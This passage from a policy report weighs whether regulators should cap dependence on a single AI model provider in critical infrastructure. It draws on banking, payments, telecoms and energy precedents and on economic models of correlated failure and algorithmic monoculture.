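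Firms usually decide which of their functions are critical, so they could also leave out a function that raises their measured dependence. A common list for each sector would prevent this, although it would need exceptions for unusual firms. A bank that doesn't know which model its fraud software uses may be tempted to leave the answer blank, which would make it appear independent. The regulator could report a range instead. In the payments example, if the remaining 20 percent of fraud screening might also run on Alder and had the same fallback, net dependence would be between 0.33 and 0.36. Using the upper figure when a supplier's model is unknown would give banks a reason to ask which model it uses.

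### How quickly the figures age

A measure of dependence can be out of date by the time it is published. According to the FSB, the three largest model providers accounted for 18 percent of those named in the British survey in 2022 and 44 percent in 2024. The Bank of England and FCA run that survey every two years, so a change of this size could happen between two editions. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded to the FSB collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often.

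More frequent surveys would cost everyone more, so some authorities suggested asking only a few important questions. For each critical function, they could ask which model version the operator uses, what share of the work it does, and when the operator last tested a fallback. Operators could update their answers whenever they changed models instead of waiting for the next survey. Many of these updates could be automatic if software inventories recorded the model version.

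Drill results also go out of date, because staff leave and a new model may need different instructions from the old one. Each r should therefore carry a date, and the regulator could reset it to zero after a year (an illustrative period) or after a major change to the main system or the fallback. An operator that changed models every two months would then have to test its fallback six times a year to keep its credit. For a hospital's discharge software, where six full drills a year may be excessive, a shorter automatic test after each change and one full drill a year might be enough.

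## Where have regulators capped reliance on one supplier, and did it work?

Regulators have capped reliance on a single company or country in banking, payments, telecoms and energy, with very uneven results. Banks keep to a limit on how much they lend to one borrower, and supervisors fine those that exceed it. India's two largest payment apps still exceed a limit that took effect in January 2021. Britain capped the share of Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker, in its new telecoms networks, then decided less than six months later to remove the company from 5G entirely. None of these rules concerns AI, but they show what makes a cap easy or hard to meet.

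### Banks' exposure to one borrower

The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree minimum standards for banks, limits how much a bank can lose if one counterparty (anyone who owes the bank money or might later) suddenly fails. Its *Large exposures* standard caps a bank's total exposure to one counterparty at 25 percent of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses while the bank keeps running. The cap is 15 percent between two banks on the official list of the world's most systemically important banks, because the failure of one could bring down the other.

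The limit is 25 percent of a bank's capital, not of its loans, so it is much stricter than it sounds. Suppose a bank has €200 billion of loans and €10 billion of Tier 1 capital. It may lend one company at most €2.5 billion, or 1.25 percent of its loans. If the company repaid nothing, the bank would lose a quarter of its capital and survive. The limit is based on the loss a bank can bear, much as grid operators hold enough reserve to cover the loss of a large power station.

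The Basel Committee agreed its large exposures standard in 2014, and it came into force on 1 January 2019, according to *Large exposures standard* (2022), a summary from the FSI, the Bank for International Settlements' training institute. The standard covers all internationally active banks, but each country has to write it into its own rules. The Committee has now reviewed every member's version, according to its *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions*. It rated Britain's version "largely compliant" in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2025).

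The standard exempts lending to governments, payments between banks that settle within the day, and exposures from trading through approved clearing houses. Banks can hardly avoid these counterparties, so the limit applies mainly to those they can choose.

#### Stopping banks from hiding an exposure

A bank could otherwise easily evade the limit by lending to five companies with the same owner. It must therefore treat counterparties as a single counterparty if one controls another, or if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the others. A company that gets half its income from another is an obvious candidate for being grouped with it.

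Banks must also identify what the funds they invest in hold, and add any sizeable holding to their other exposures to the same company. If a bank can't identify a fund's holdings, and its investment exceeds 0.25 percent of its Tier 1 capital, it must assign the whole investment to an "unknown client". All such investments count together as exposure to one counterparty, subject to the 25 percent limit, so a bank looks more concentrated when it can't identify what its funds hold.

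A guarantee moves the exposure to the guarantor. For 13 consecutive quarters between 2021 and 2024, Nordea Finance Finland wrongly counted guaranteed debts against the customers who owed them. It had exceeded the 25 percent limit, and in March the ECB (2026) fined it €2.26 million for the breach and for misreporting its exposures.

#### Whether the limit works

A bank that breaches the limit must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly. It can usually do this by selling part of a loan, obtaining a guarantee or raising more capital. A bank that joins the list of the most important banks has 12 months to meet the 15 percent limit.

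Banks seem to comply routinely with the large exposures limit, but it is hard to prove that the limit has prevented failures, since nobody observes the losses that banks avoided. It doesn't prevent every failure. Retail Banker International reported that the ECB fined Banca Popolare di Vicenza €2.5 million for exceeding the limit for about four months from December 2015. In June 2017 the Italian government committed €17 billion to cleaning up that bank and another, though the excess exposure may not have caused the collapse.

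Like the concentration check in EU law, the 25 percent limit applies to each bank separately, so many banks can still depend on the same borrower. The lower limit on exposures between the largest banks addresses one part of this problem, the danger that trouble at one will spread to the others.

### India's limit on payment apps

India's Unified Payments Interface, or UPI, lets people pay instantly from their bank accounts, often through another company's app. In November 2020, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the system, announced that it would cap each of these outside apps at 30 percent of all UPI payments, measured over the preceding three months. New apps had to comply from 1 January 2021, and apps already above the limit had two more years. The rule binds the app companies and the banks that connect them to UPI but not banks' own apps, as the Deccan Chronicle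 noted.

NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) explains how to calculate each app's share. NPCI counts successful payments by number, not value, and attributes each to the payer's app, even if a shop requested the money through a different one. Refunds, cashback and payouts to merchants count towards the total but not towards any app's share, which lowers the measured shares a little. The figures should be reliable, because NPCI's central system processes the payments and banks must report any that bypass it.

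An app gets a first warning at 25 percent. Above 27 percent it must show what it is doing to stay within the limit, and above 30 percent it must stop accepting new customers. Existing customers can keep using it to pay, even if they change phones. NPCI may grant an exemption, normally for up to six months. During that time the app can accept up to half of the people who ask to join. If the app still doesn't comply, NPCI can penalise it or block its new customers from the central system.

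#### Two extensions and perhaps a third

The largest apps have not yet had to comply with the cap. NPCI moved their deadline to the end of 2024 in its *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022), citing UPI's potential and the need for other companies and banks to reach more customers. It later moved the deadline to 31 December 2026 in a second circular, according to Inc42's *NPCI Extends Deadline For 30% Market Cap On UPI Apps Till 2026*. The table gives the two largest apps' shares from Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026).

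| App | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| Both | 85.1% | 77.0% |

Smaller rivals have gained ground without enforcement of the cap. If these trends continued, Google Pay's share would fall to 30 percent in about eight months, but PhonePe's would take more than eleven years. Barring new customers would speed this up only gradually. Even if PhonePe's payments stopped growing, its rivals' combined payments would have to nearly double before its share fell to 30 percent.

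At the end of November 2026, people familiar with the matter told Business Standard that NPCI would probably postpone the deadline again, perhaps for a shorter time, but had not yet decided. One reason was that small apps earned little that they could spend on attracting customers. A merchant fee on UPI payments might have helped them, but merchants still pay none. Until it granted the second extension, NPCI had also limited how many users WhatsApp Pay, a potential rival to the largest apps, could serve.

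PhonePe's co-founder Rahul Chari argues that systemic risk is "a solved engineering problem" because customers can easily replace one app with another. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is largely right about the apps, since a customer whose app fails can reach the same bank account through another. A cap on apps also does nothing to reduce reliance on the central system, which every app needs.

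The missed deadlines are more informative because customers could easily switch apps. India had more than 50 UPI apps in 2021, but the cap still didn't bring the leaders below 30 percent, because most customers had no reason to leave an app that worked. Strict enforcement would have required the leading apps to turn away new customers immediately, to reduce a danger that most of those customers had never noticed.

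### Britain's limit on Huawei equipment

Britain's 35 percent cap began as advice. On 28 January 2020, the NCSC (2020), the government's cyber security agency, told telecoms operators to limit equipment from "high risk vendors", suppliers that it thought posed a particular danger to national security. Huawei was the most important. Operators were to keep such suppliers out of the core of the network, which controls everything else, and within these limits elsewhere:

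| Part of the network | Share that one high-risk supplier could have |
|---|---|
| 5G access network | 35% of expected traffic and 35% of base station sites |
| Full-fibre broadband | 35% of the premises the network can serve |
| Other functions in these networks | 35% of each type of equipment |

The limits applied separately to each operator's network. The 5G limit used two measures, so an operator could not comply by putting Huawei equipment only at its busiest sites. Operators already above the limits had three years to get below them. The NCSC told operators never to use two high-risk suppliers in the same network.

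The agency said that 35 percent balanced the risk from these suppliers against the need for variety. Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab gave the same two reasons in the House of Commons that day, and said that the government could review the cap sooner if trusted alternatives arrived sooner, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 28th January 2020* (2020). Neither explained why the figure was 35 percent. The government had estimated Huawei's share in July 2019 at 35 percent of mobile access networks and 44 percent of full fibre. The cap therefore roughly matched Huawei's existing mobile share, although some operators were above it.

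#### From a cap to removal

On 15 May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's use of American technology to make chips. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts and tools, and that the agency could no longer vouch for their security. On 14 July ministers decided that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and remove all of it by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

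The cap survived as a step towards removal. It became law in October 2022, when the government sent a binding order to 35 companies. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* set these deadlines:

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| At most 35% Huawei in 5G access networks | 31 July 2023 |
| At most 35% Huawei in full fibre | 31 October 2023 |
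| No Huawei in the core | 31 December 2023 |
| No Huawei in 5G | 31 December 2027 |

The NCSC's three-year period would have ended in January 2023. Donelan (2022), the minister responsible, said in *2022 Statement of the 5G Network Removal of Huawei Equipment* that the original timetable could have caused outages for millions of customers because the pandemic and supply shortages had delayed the work. Even the later deadlines were difficult to meet, and BT, one of the largest operators, missed the one for removing Huawei equipment from its core network.

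Operators also had trouble identifying the equipment covered by a separate ban on products that the American sanctions had changed. Some asked for more guidance or more time, according to the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022). The government still had the ban take effect immediately, but promised that the NCSC would help operators before any enforcement.

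Full fibre has looser rules because it had fewer alternative suppliers. Operators don't have to remove Huawei from it, and the direction gives no end date for the 35 percent limit there. Huawei objected that the measures would make Britain rely too much on its competitors. This objection has some force for 5G, where the two main alternatives were Ericsson and Nokia. If those two replace all of Huawei's equipment, at least one of them will have half the market or more.

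The British government abandoned its 35 percent cap as a permanent policy for 5G before any deadline arrived, so the case is poor evidence on whether such a cap works over the long term. It does show that operators can need years to replace a supplier, and that a government may decide even a capped share is too much.

### Spain's gas and Europe's raw materials

Spain limits dependence on a country instead of a company. Under rules dating from 2007, no single country should supply more than 50 percent of its gas, down from an earlier limit of 60 percent. If a country exceeds the limit, larger gas companies must diversify their purchases. Small companies are exempt. Companies control their contracts but not the national total, and Algeria still supplied more than half of Spain's gas imports in some years of the 2010s.

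Spain's limit faced a serious test at the end of October 2021, when Algeria stopped sending gas through the pipeline that crosses Morocco. Spain kept receiving Algerian gas through a direct undersea pipeline and bought more liquefied gas by ship, and in 2022 the United States became its largest supplier. The limit may have encouraged companies to keep a variety of contracts. But Spain could use those contracts only because it had several terminals that could receive the ships, and most of its neighbours had fewer.

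The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act, in force since May 2024, sets a target that by 2030 no single non-EU country should supply more than 65 percent of the EU's yearly consumption of any strategic raw material. The target applies at each relevant stage of processing, which matters because several countries may mine an ore that only one refines. The EU and its governments are supposed to work towards it, partly by speeding up permits for mines and refineries. No company has to keep its own purchases below 65 percent, and nobody pays a fine if the EU misses the target.

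The EU set this benchmark long after it had come to depend on China, which refined practically all the heavy rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, that the EU consumed. The target was for 2030, too late to help when China began requiring export licences for several of these metals in April 2025. Some European car-parts factories had to stop production within a couple of months.

### Why some limits were easier to meet

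| Rule | Who must comply | Control over the share | Alternatives | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, 25% or 15% of capital | Each bank | High | Many borrowers | Binding, with fines for breaches |
| UPI, 30% of payments | Apps and their banks | Low | Many apps, little reason to switch | Large apps still exempt, deadline 31 December |
| Huawei in 5G, 35% | Each operator | High, but slow | Two main ones | Binding until removal by the end of 2027 |
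| Huawei in full fibre, 35% | Each operator | High, but slow | Fewer than in mobile | Binding, no end date |
| Spanish gas, 50% | Larger gas companies | Partial | Gas by ship | Binding |
| EU raw materials, 65% | No individual company | Very low | Few for some materials | Target for 2030 |

Much of the difference seems to depend on how far the capped company controls its own share. A bank can stay under its limit by refusing a loan, and an operator can do so by ordering different equipment. PhonePe can turn away new customers, but its share also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose one app has 28 percent of payments and another, with 20 percent, closes. If the closed app's customers move to the remaining apps in proportion to their size, the first app rises to 35 percent and breaks a 30 percent cap even though it did nothing to grow.

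The timing of a cap also matters. A bank checks a loan against the limit before it lends, so it rarely has to undo anything. In India, Britain and the raw materials market, the authorities acted after the dependence had formed, and someone had to replace a supplier that already worked. As the deadline approached, enforcing the cap would have caused immediate, visible harm to prevent a harm that was uncertain. NPCI and the British government both extended their deadlines, which was probably sensible in each case, but large companies may learn that they can wait.

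### What carries over to AI

#### Counting rules

The most useful precedent is the Basel standard's method of counting exposures. Applied to hospitals, its rule on connected counterparties would count three discharge programs that all run on Alder, the invented model family from earlier examples, as one source. A hospital would have to add any program whose model it could not identify to an "unknown model" total with its own limit.

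Regulators could count fallbacks in the same way as guarantees. Suppose a group of hospitals uses Alder for 60 percent of its discharges and has a tested fallback on Birch for half of those. A regulator could reduce the group's recorded dependence on Alder to 30 percent and count the other 30 percent against Birch. If hospitals across the country named Birch as their fallback, its total would grow large enough to make their shared reliance obvious, even though few of them normally used it.

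Spain's rule suggests counting providers by country as well, because one US government order could restrict two American providers at once. The NCSC's rule against having two high-risk suppliers in one network addressed a similar problem.

India's measurement method would be hard to copy for AI. NPCI can count payments because it runs the system they all pass through, whereas requests to AI models go to many providers and cloud companies, and no single body sees them all.

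#### Leaving a supplier

A bank that exceeds its limit can often sell part of a loan to another bank, and the borrower may hardly notice, but a hospital that stops using an AI system has to rebuild the work that depended on it. Similar rebuilding took the Pentagon more than six months. Requiring AI users to get back under a limit quickly, as the Basel standard requires of banks, could therefore do more harm than exceeding it. Warnings issued before the limit is reached, like NPCI's at 25 and 27 percent, would suit AI better.

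Replacing a model should still be faster than replacing equipment on thousands of masts. British operators first had three years to comply, which would cover several generations of models. A cap on one version could be irrelevant by then, so a transition that long makes sense only for a cap on a provider.

Applied to AI, NPCI's approach of blocking new customers while letting existing ones stay would avoid sudden disruption. But a hospital that adopted AI late would be unable to use the same system as its neighbours. The approach might not reduce dependence either, because existing customers can give an AI system far more work without signing up again. For example, a bank that starts with one agent for customer complaints may have twenty agents a year later.

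#### How many suppliers a cap requires

A cap that applies to every supplier also sets a minimum number of suppliers. Under a 50 percent cap, two are enough only if they split the work equally. A 35 percent cap requires at least three, and a 30 percent cap at least four. Britain's cap set no such minimum because it covered only high-risk suppliers and did not limit Ericsson or Nokia. India exempted banks' own apps from its cap.

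An AI cap meant to protect against any provider's failure could not exempt trusted providers, since they can have outages too. If only two models had the approvals hospitals need, a 40 percent cap on gross dependence would leave at least a fifth of the work to staff or simpler software.

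## Would a numerical cap do more good than harm?

A cap makes some operators use an AI system they would not have chosen, but fewer of them fail at the same time. Whether it does more good than harm depends mainly on how much worse the alternative systems are, and how much worse it is for ten hospitals to lose their software on the same day than on ten different days.

### When spreading the work reduces harm

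Suppose ten operators without fallbacks each rely on an AI model that fails on 1 percent of days. Whether they all share one model or each use a different one that fails independently, an average of 0.1 operators fail per day. If harm is proportional to the number of operators that fail, a cap would not reduce average harm.

Now suppose that harm rises with the square of the number, so that two simultaneous failures do four times as much harm as one, and ten do a hundred times as much. One shared model then causes an expected harm of 0.01 × 100, or 1.0 per day. For n operators with independent models that each fail with probability p,

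expected harm = np(1 − p) + (np)²

With ten operators and p at 1 percent, this is 0.099 + 0.01, or about 0.11. Expected harm falls by almost nine tenths, although no model has become more reliable. More than half of the improvement comes from adding just one more model:

| Models in use | Operators per model | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.21 |
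| 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

A fairly loose cap could therefore do much of the good of a strict one.

The alternatives may be less reliable, however. If the ten models each failed on more than about 6.4 percent of days, expected harm would exceed 1.0 and the single good model would be the better choice. The ten models can therefore be much less reliable than the single model and still cause less expected harm, but this margin shrinks quickly if they tend to fail together.

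| Correlation between any two models' failures | Expected harm if all ten fail on 1% of days | Failure rate above which one good model is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0% |

The argument for a cap is much stronger for outages and withdrawals, which may affect only one provider, than for wrong answers, which models from different providers often share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models made more similar trading decisions, whether or not they came from the same provider.

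Harm seems to rise roughly with the square of the number of failures for hospitals that can send patients to their neighbours until the neighbours are full. For routine letters, it probably rises in proportion to the number of failures. A single failure may also do nearly all the damage, for example if it exposes a patient database that all ten operators share. Ten independent models would then be worse than one, because the chance that at least one of them fails is 9.6 percent instead of 1 percent.

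### What operators leave out of their choice

Even if simultaneous failures are especially harmful, operators may not avoid them on their own. Suppose nine of the ten operators already share a model, and the tenth is choosing between that model and an independent one. Its own chance of failure is 1 percent either way. But if harm rises with the square of the number of operators that fail at once, joining the others raises the expected public harm from 0.82 to 1.0. The operator bears little of this increase, so a slightly lower price could persuade it to join. It may even prefer to fail alongside the others, because customers are less likely to blame it for an outage that hit everyone.

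Economists call such harm to others an externality, and it is the main economic argument for a cap. Shelby writes that concentration turns "individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability".

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, illustrates another risk, that a shared provider attracts attackers. In its example, a profit-seeking criminal who fears punishment prefers the shared provider to a small target once about 36 institutions depend on it, while an attacker who mainly wants to cause disruption prefers it once about five do.

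They then calculate the average loss per institution in the worst 5 percent of cases. When the chance of an attack is fixed at 3 percent, this loss stays at 0.75 (in arbitrary units) however many institutions join. When attackers respond to the size of the target, the loss rises from 0.16 with one institution to 1.15 with very many.

Nagaraj and Lee also warn against being reassured by how few incidents there have been. Most cyberattacks come from criminals who avoid targets that would bring heavy retaliation, so past incidents reveal little about the rarer attacker who would choose the shared provider. This is plausible, but it also means that past incidents are a weak test of their argument.

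In another of their simulations, 200 connected firms each spend too little on preventing attacks because each ignores the danger it poses to the others. Requiring a minimum level of prevention at every firm cuts expected harm by 39 percent. Prevention here means removing an agent's power to do something irreversible, such as sending a payment that nobody can recall, so the result supports minimum safety requirements more directly than it supports a cap.

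To address concentration itself, they want both caps and a charge that rises with the number of institutions using the same provider, because they think the EU and British rules only assess the danger. Their reasoning seems to favour the charge at least as much as the cap. If the problem is that an operator doesn't pay for the risk it adds, a charge corrects this directly and still lets an operator use the popular model when it has an unusually good reason to.

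### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Sharing an algorithm can also do harm when nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that choose in random order, each hiring one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

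If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second usually has to take the algorithm's second choice. If each firm asked its own recruiter instead, the second firm would often get its recruiter's first choice, because the two recruiters would sometimes prefer different people. Two independent opinions contain more information than one opinion used twice, and this can outweigh a small advantage in the algorithm's accuracy.

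The proof requires two conditions. When independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking, because the competitor is then more likely to leave the best candidate available. Under these conditions, for recruiters of any accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

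This example uses the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to a firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm 60 percent. The table gives a firm's average gain.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
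|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever method the other uses, so both use it and each gains 123.6. Each would have gained 124.1 if both had kept their recruiters. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7 percent of the time instead of 11.6 percent.

The loss here is less than half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example in which it is about 4 percent, and one with three firms in which each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also show that everyone gains from sharing the algorithm if it is accurate enough. In one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and in some cases with 15 candidates a firm does better with the same ranking as its competitor than with an equally accurate independent one.

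Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the damage in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 result.) With any number of firms and sources of advice, the firms' own choices always achieve at least half of the best possible total.

The proof compares the firms' choices with the best arrangement. Either the firms have already hired candidates who account for at least half of the value that the best arrangement would have secured, or at least half of that value was still available when they chose. In the second case, they could have reached it by changing their source of advice, and since none of them wants to change, they must already be doing about as well. The proof holds only if each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. With severe enough bias, the loss has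 no limit.

A guarantee of half offers a hospital system little reassurance, but it does limit how bad free choice of advisers can be in this setting. It is also doubtful how much of the theory applies to critical infrastructure, because the harm arises from firms competing for the same few candidates. Something similar could happen when several grid operators' agents try to book the same repair crews. But a hospital writing a discharge paper uses up nothing that another hospital needs, so the result gives little support for a cap there.

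### The proposal to ban dominant algorithms

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), philosopher Kathleen Creel and law professor Deborah Hellman argue that a single employer who uses a poor screening tool does not wrong the applicants it mistakenly rejects, because employers have no general duty to choose well. But if most employers use the same tool, its mistakes can shut a person out of a whole field of work. Excluding someone that widely requires a justification, which a mistaken rule cannot provide.

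The "conceptually simplest solution", they write, is to make it illegal for one company or its algorithms to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending. They encourage this but don't define dominance or suggest a percentage. They also doubt that it would be enough, because companies that train on the same data may produce algorithms that reject the same people. In one of their examples, developers of clinical algorithms drew their patient data disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York, so several competing products could share the same blind spots.

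Creel and Hellman therefore recommend adding randomness. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One algorithm finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If employers choose between the two algorithms at random for each decision, both Alice and Juan have a chance of passing some employer's screening, and the employers' decisions are no less accurate.

The same idea could help with outages. If ten hospitals each use a different model, the loss of one model stops all the AI work at one hospital. If each hospital instead splits its requests at random among all ten models, losing one affects a tenth of the work at every hospital, which staff can probably handle by hand. Each hospital would also gain experience with all ten models, but it would have to test and pay for them all, which few hospitals could afford.

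### A defence of monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof, so he knows the case against monoculture well.

They reject the objection that a shared algorithm excludes more people. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. Using different algorithms doesn't protect any particular person either. A candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still end up with no job if each firm hires a different first choice. They accept that a shared algorithm with an extreme bias could exclude a whole social group, but argue that varied algorithms can do so too, and that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

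Hedden and Raghavan also reject two objections about people's control over their own prospects. The first is that a rejected applicant can't do better elsewhere if every firm uses the same scores. They reply that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications. The second is that everyone will learn to game a single test. They reply that applicants can game one firm's test even when every firm has its own.

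They grant two objections about information. Firms with different algorithms collectively know more about the candidates, so they tend to hire better people. Variety also produces more exploration. If everyone follows one algorithm and a good option has an unlucky start, nobody may ever try it again. They prove this advantage in a simple model where everyone picks whatever looks best so far. In that model, separate groups are more likely than one large group to eventually discover the better of two options.

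#### Combining several models into one

According to Hedden and Raghavan, a shared algorithm can overcome much of this disadvantage if it is an ensemble, which combines the scores of many algorithms. In their simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people, separate algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse than either. They admit that an ensemble may be impractical, because someone has to collect all the data and build all the algorithms for it.

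They add that competition limits the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm missed. Competition may help less when AI agents make the choices. Ezaki and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, while people adapted.

#### What carries over to infrastructure

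The paper is mainly about hiring, and it leaves medicine and criminal justice to future work. Its reply to the concern about exclusion depends on there being a fixed number of jobs. There is no fixed number of payments for banks to approve, so banks that share a fraud model could all block the same honest customer. Hedden and Raghavan accept this point for film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor.

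The argument about exploration applies well here, and it supports a cap. If every grid operator uses Alder, the invented model from earlier examples, nobody learns whether Birch is better at spotting a rare fault. Keeping some operators on Birch would provide evidence on this and keep a second model in working order.

An ensemble could reduce wrong answers in infrastructure too, but its effect on outages depends on how engineers build it. Suppose it combines three models that each fail independently on 1 percent of days. If it needs all three to work, it fails on about 3 percent of days. If it needs any two, it fails on about 0.03 percent. But if every hospital uses the same ensemble, a fault in the software that combines the models would cause an outage at all of them.

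Hedden and Raghavan do not examine any objections about a model that stops working or that a government withdraws. Their defence therefore weakens the argument for capping an AI system's use on the grounds that it makes similar judgements everywhere, but it does not address the argument about simultaneous outages.

### Practical objections and replies

#### Quality and supply

A cap may force operators to use worse models every day to guard against a rare event. Suppose a country's hospitals discharge 1 million patients a year using the best available model, and that this model makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 cases, while the next-best model makes one in 3 of every 1,000. A 60 percent cap on gross dependence would move 400,000 discharges to the weaker model and cause about 800 more serious mistakes a year. The cap would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than that.

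Supporters can reply that a cap on net dependence avoids most of this harm. Hospitals could keep the best model for everyday work and use the weaker one only as a tested fallback. If they needed the fallback for two days a year, it would cause about 11 additional mistakes instead of 800. The gap between models may also be small for many tasks, in which case even a cap on gross dependence would reduce quality only slightly.

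There may also be too few capable providers. With three providers and a 40 percent cap, each would get at least 20 percent of the work, however poor or expensive its model is. But that guaranteed demand would give new companies a reason to seek the approvals hospitals require. Regulators could limit the damage by announcing the cap early and enforcing it only once enough approved models have spare capacity.

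#### Security

A cap that leads to more providers gives attackers more companies to break into, and a small provider may be unable to afford the defences of a large one. Whether this makes a cap harmful depends on what an attacker can reach through one provider. If breaking into a provider affects only its own customers, spreading operators among several providers reduces the damage from each attack, but if every provider has access to the same national patient register, each additional provider gives attackers another way to reach it.

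Nagaraj and Lee's model supports arguments on both sides. In it, splitting operators among providers makes each provider a less attractive target, but strengthening a shared provider's defences increases the number of customers it can have before attackers concentrate on it. A well-defended large provider could therefore be safer than several weak ones, though good defences would not protect its customers from a government order.

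#### Cost to small operators

A second AI system has costs that hardly depend on the operator's size, such as testing, staff training and legal review. If these came to €200,000 a year, a hospital that discharges 50,000 patients a year would pay €4 per patient, while one that discharges 2,500 would pay €80.

A limit on the whole sector would not have to place this burden on every hospital. Small hospitals could each use a single model, as long as they didn't all choose the same one, or the rule could exempt them, as Spain exempts small gas companies. An exemption would create a gap if small hospitals together treated many patients and all bought the same software. Without an exemption, somebody would have to decide which hospitals must give up the popular model, and any method of choosing would seem unfair to the hospitals that had to switch.

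#### The number and how it moves

Any percentage will look arbitrary, as Britain's unexplained 35 percent limit on Huawei did, but regulators can derive one from the loss a service can bear, as the Basel Committee did for banks. To take an invented figure, if drills show that a region's hospitals can cope for two days with a quarter of their discharges stopped, that suggests a cap of 25 percent on net dependence. The exact number may matter less than critics fear, since in the ten-operator example the move from one model to two helped more than all the later moves combined.

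A cap could be dangerous in an emergency because a provider's share rises when a competitor leaves the market. Suppose three models serve 35, 35 and 30 percent of hospitals under a 40 percent cap, and the smallest provider shuts down. At least one of the others would have to exceed the cap to keep every hospital supplied, so strict enforcement would stop some hospitals from switching to the backup they had prepared. The rule would therefore have to let providers exceed the cap during an outage and give them time to return below it.

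#### Business freedom

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act rejected strict limits partly because they might interfere with firms' business and freedom of contract. This concern is reasonable, particularly for a bank with an excellent fallback, since a cap on gross dependence would not account for the fallback.

Freedom of contract is a weaker argument against a cap when people outside the contract bear much of the harm. Patients don't choose the model that their hospital uses, and a shop can't choose the one that checks its customers' payments. For a similar reason, banks already accept limits on how much they may lend to one borrower. Evidence can show how much freedom a cap would take away, but people may still disagree about how large a gain in public safety would justify that loss.

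### What evidence would decide these disputes

Most of the practical objections depend on facts that regulators or researchers could establish for a particular service.

| Objection | Evidence that would strengthen it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes are weaker | Trials on real work find many more serious mistakes | Trials find little difference on the task in question |
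| Too few providers are capable | Few seek approval even after regulators announce a cap | Several gain approval and have spare capacity |
| More suppliers need securing | Staged attacks on small providers reach records that all operators share | A break-in reaches only one provider's customers |
| Small operators pay too much | Pilot projects find high costs for each patient or payment | Shared contracts and testing keep those costs low |
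| The threshold is arbitrary | Drills find no level of loss at which harm rises sharply | Drills find a clear level that services can bear |
| Shares move when a rival exits | Exits are common and operators need years to adjust | Exits are rare or operators can adjust within months |
| Business freedom suffers | Operators abandon valuable uses of AI to comply | Most comply by testing a fallback |

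A cap would still achieve little if harm rose only in proportion to the number of failures. Researchers could test this with past outages. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 disrupted hundreds of American hospitals. Presumably some were in areas where the other hospitals kept working, and some were in areas where most hospitals had trouble at once. If delays and deaths per affected hospital were much higher in the second group, that would be good evidence that simultaneous failures do extra harm. If they were about the same in both groups, the main argument for a cap on hospital systems would be much weaker.

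## What rules could reduce the danger without a cap?

Regulators can let operators choose the same AI system and still reduce the harm from losing it. Electricity grids hold reserves for the loss of their largest source of power, and the EU makes banks keep a working account at a second clearing house. Similar rules for AI would cost operators money, and most would address only some kinds of failure.

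### Planning for the largest loss

Supply and demand on a power grid must match from second to second. If a large power station stops without warning, the frequency of the current (normally 50 hertz in Britain) starts to fall. If it falls too far, automatic switches cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The grid operator therefore pays for batteries and other fast reserves that replace the missing power within seconds.

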